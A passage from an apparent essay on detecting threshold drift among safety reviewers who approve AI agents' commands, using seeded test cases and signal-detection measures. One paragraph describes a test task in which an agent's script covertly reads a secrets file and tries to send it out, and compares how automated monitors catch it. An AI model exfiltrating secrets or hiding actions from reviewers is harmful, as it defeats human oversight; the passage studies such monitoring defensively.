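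Measuring one person reliably takes many test items. At first, 93 projected items per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. By the end, the same reliability required 189 items, because nearly every officer caught nearly every item. For decisions that affect an individual, such as sending them for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 159 to 324 items.

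The airport's data can't show whether anyone's threshold moved. The system counted rejected bags, but officers also reject bags for breaking the rules on liquids or electronics, so the counts don't give a usable false-alarm rate. The average hit rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues suggest that officers may have become better at detection or more familiar with the images. But the hit rate would also have risen if officers had only become stricter. A company will have the same problem if it seeds dangerous commands without safe ones.

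A seeded case must also look real. The Houston Forensic Science Center submits invented cases to its own analysts, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. Analysts completed 901 of these cases and recognised 51 as tests. Sometimes the handwriting on a form was too neat to be a police officer's. One examiner correctly identified a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. In AI review, the clues might be a project nobody in the company has heard of or a timestamp that doesn't fit.

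The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This helps the laboratory improve its tests and lets it exclude recognised ones from its estimates. However, the reward made analysts very alert to the programme, and safety reviewers might likewise start looking for tests instead of judging commands. Analysts also completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, so we can learn almost nothing about their thresholds from the results. Seeded cases need to be hard enough that reviewers get some wrong.

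A programme like this needs staff who don't review cases. Hundl and colleagues estimate that it takes at least two people full-time. Someone also has to intercept flags on seeded cases so that colleagues don't investigate nonexistent dangers. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report.

### How many cases to seed

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 commands a month, two of them unsafe. The organisation adds 25 unsafe and 25 safe commands, or about 5%. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) reports that about the same rate is typical in British exam marking, where examiners unknowingly mark some answers whose correct mark is already settled.

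After a month, the standard error of one reviewer's c would be about 0.19, so the test could reliably detect only a shift of at least about 0.77 between two months. For a team of 20, assuming the same individual variation as before, it could detect a shift of about 0.26 in the average c or about 0.37 in d'. Monthly figures are therefore useful for teams, but judgments about individuals should wait for several months of data.

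Seeding at this rate also raises the share of unsafe commands from 0.2% to 2.6%. If reviewers noticed and responded fully, c would fall by about 1.9, according to the formula for the best threshold. People adjust much less than that in experiments, but seeding can still cause the drift it is meant to measure. An organisation should start seeding well before it needs the data and keep the rate constant. If it begins only after an incident, it won't be able to tell the effect of the report from the effect of the seeds.

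Some cases should appear twice, once before an incident report circulates and once after. Exam boards already have data of this kind, because markers sometimes receive the same test answer more than once, and Ofqual's guide *Quality of marking* asks boards to submit every instance. The most useful repeats are borderline cases. If a reviewer's threshold falls by 0.3, their flag rate will rise from 50% to about 62% for a borderline command, but only from 2% to about 4% for one they rarely flagged. Across a team that sees 400 borderline repeats, flags would rise from about 200 to 247, an increase of more than three standard errors if we ignore differences between reviewers. Changing file names and other details would make the repeats harder to recognise.

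### Choosing a remedy

If only the threshold has moved, the organisation should first decide whether it wants the old one back, since an incident report can give reviewers good reason to become stricter. To restore the old threshold, the organisation can restate it to reviewers, preferably as a trade-off such as "block a command if you would accept 20 needless interruptions to prevent one accident like this", with examples from both sides of the threshold. An instruction alone can move a threshold, as the X-ray experiment by Sterchi and colleagues showed.

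Feedback can also move a reviewer's threshold, but feedback on unsafe cases alone pushes it in one direction. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked students to search images for a target that appeared in 4% of them. One condition added enough images with targets to raise that share to 44%. People were told about the added images and got feedback only on those. They became stricter, but the evidence that they discriminated better was unconvincing. Reviewers who have become too strict would instead need feedback that includes the safe commands they stopped.

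The effect may not last, either. Chen and Howe cite studies in which the effects of a short block with many targets wore off within a few dozen trials. An organisation that uses feedback to restore a threshold should probably spread the feedback over weeks instead of giving it all in a single training session.

If discrimination has fallen, reviewers need training on the cases they misjudge or better information about each case. Telling them to be stricter or more lenient won't restore discrimination. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows how much information can matter, though it tested automated reviewers, not people. In one of its tasks, an agent runs a script that is supposed to check a project's dependencies, but the script also reads a file of secrets and tries to send it out, which the command doesn't reveal. One automated reviewer blocked 8.8% of dangerous commands and 8.8% of their safe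 counterparts, a d' of 0. The paper's own system, which receives a report of each command's effects, blocked 84.3% and 1.0%, a d' of 3.3. Without that report, the system blocked 61.8% of the safe commands.

A team's average can stay steady while a few reviewers drift. British exam boards agree in advance how far a mark may be from the correct one, and can stop a marker who goes outside that tolerance, according to the official guidance *Marking and moderation*. The response should depend on the direction of the errors. A marker who is always too harsh may only need to recalibrate, whereas one who is too harsh on some answers and too generous on others is having trouble telling good work from bad. Likewise, a safety reviewer who stops too many safe commands but misses few unsafe ones needs different help from one who stops too many safe commands and also misses many unsafe ones.

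The organisation could give its chosen remedy to a random half of the team first and continue seeding cases for everyone. Comparing the two halves would show whether the remedy changed c or d' as intended or reviewers were returning to their old habits anyway.
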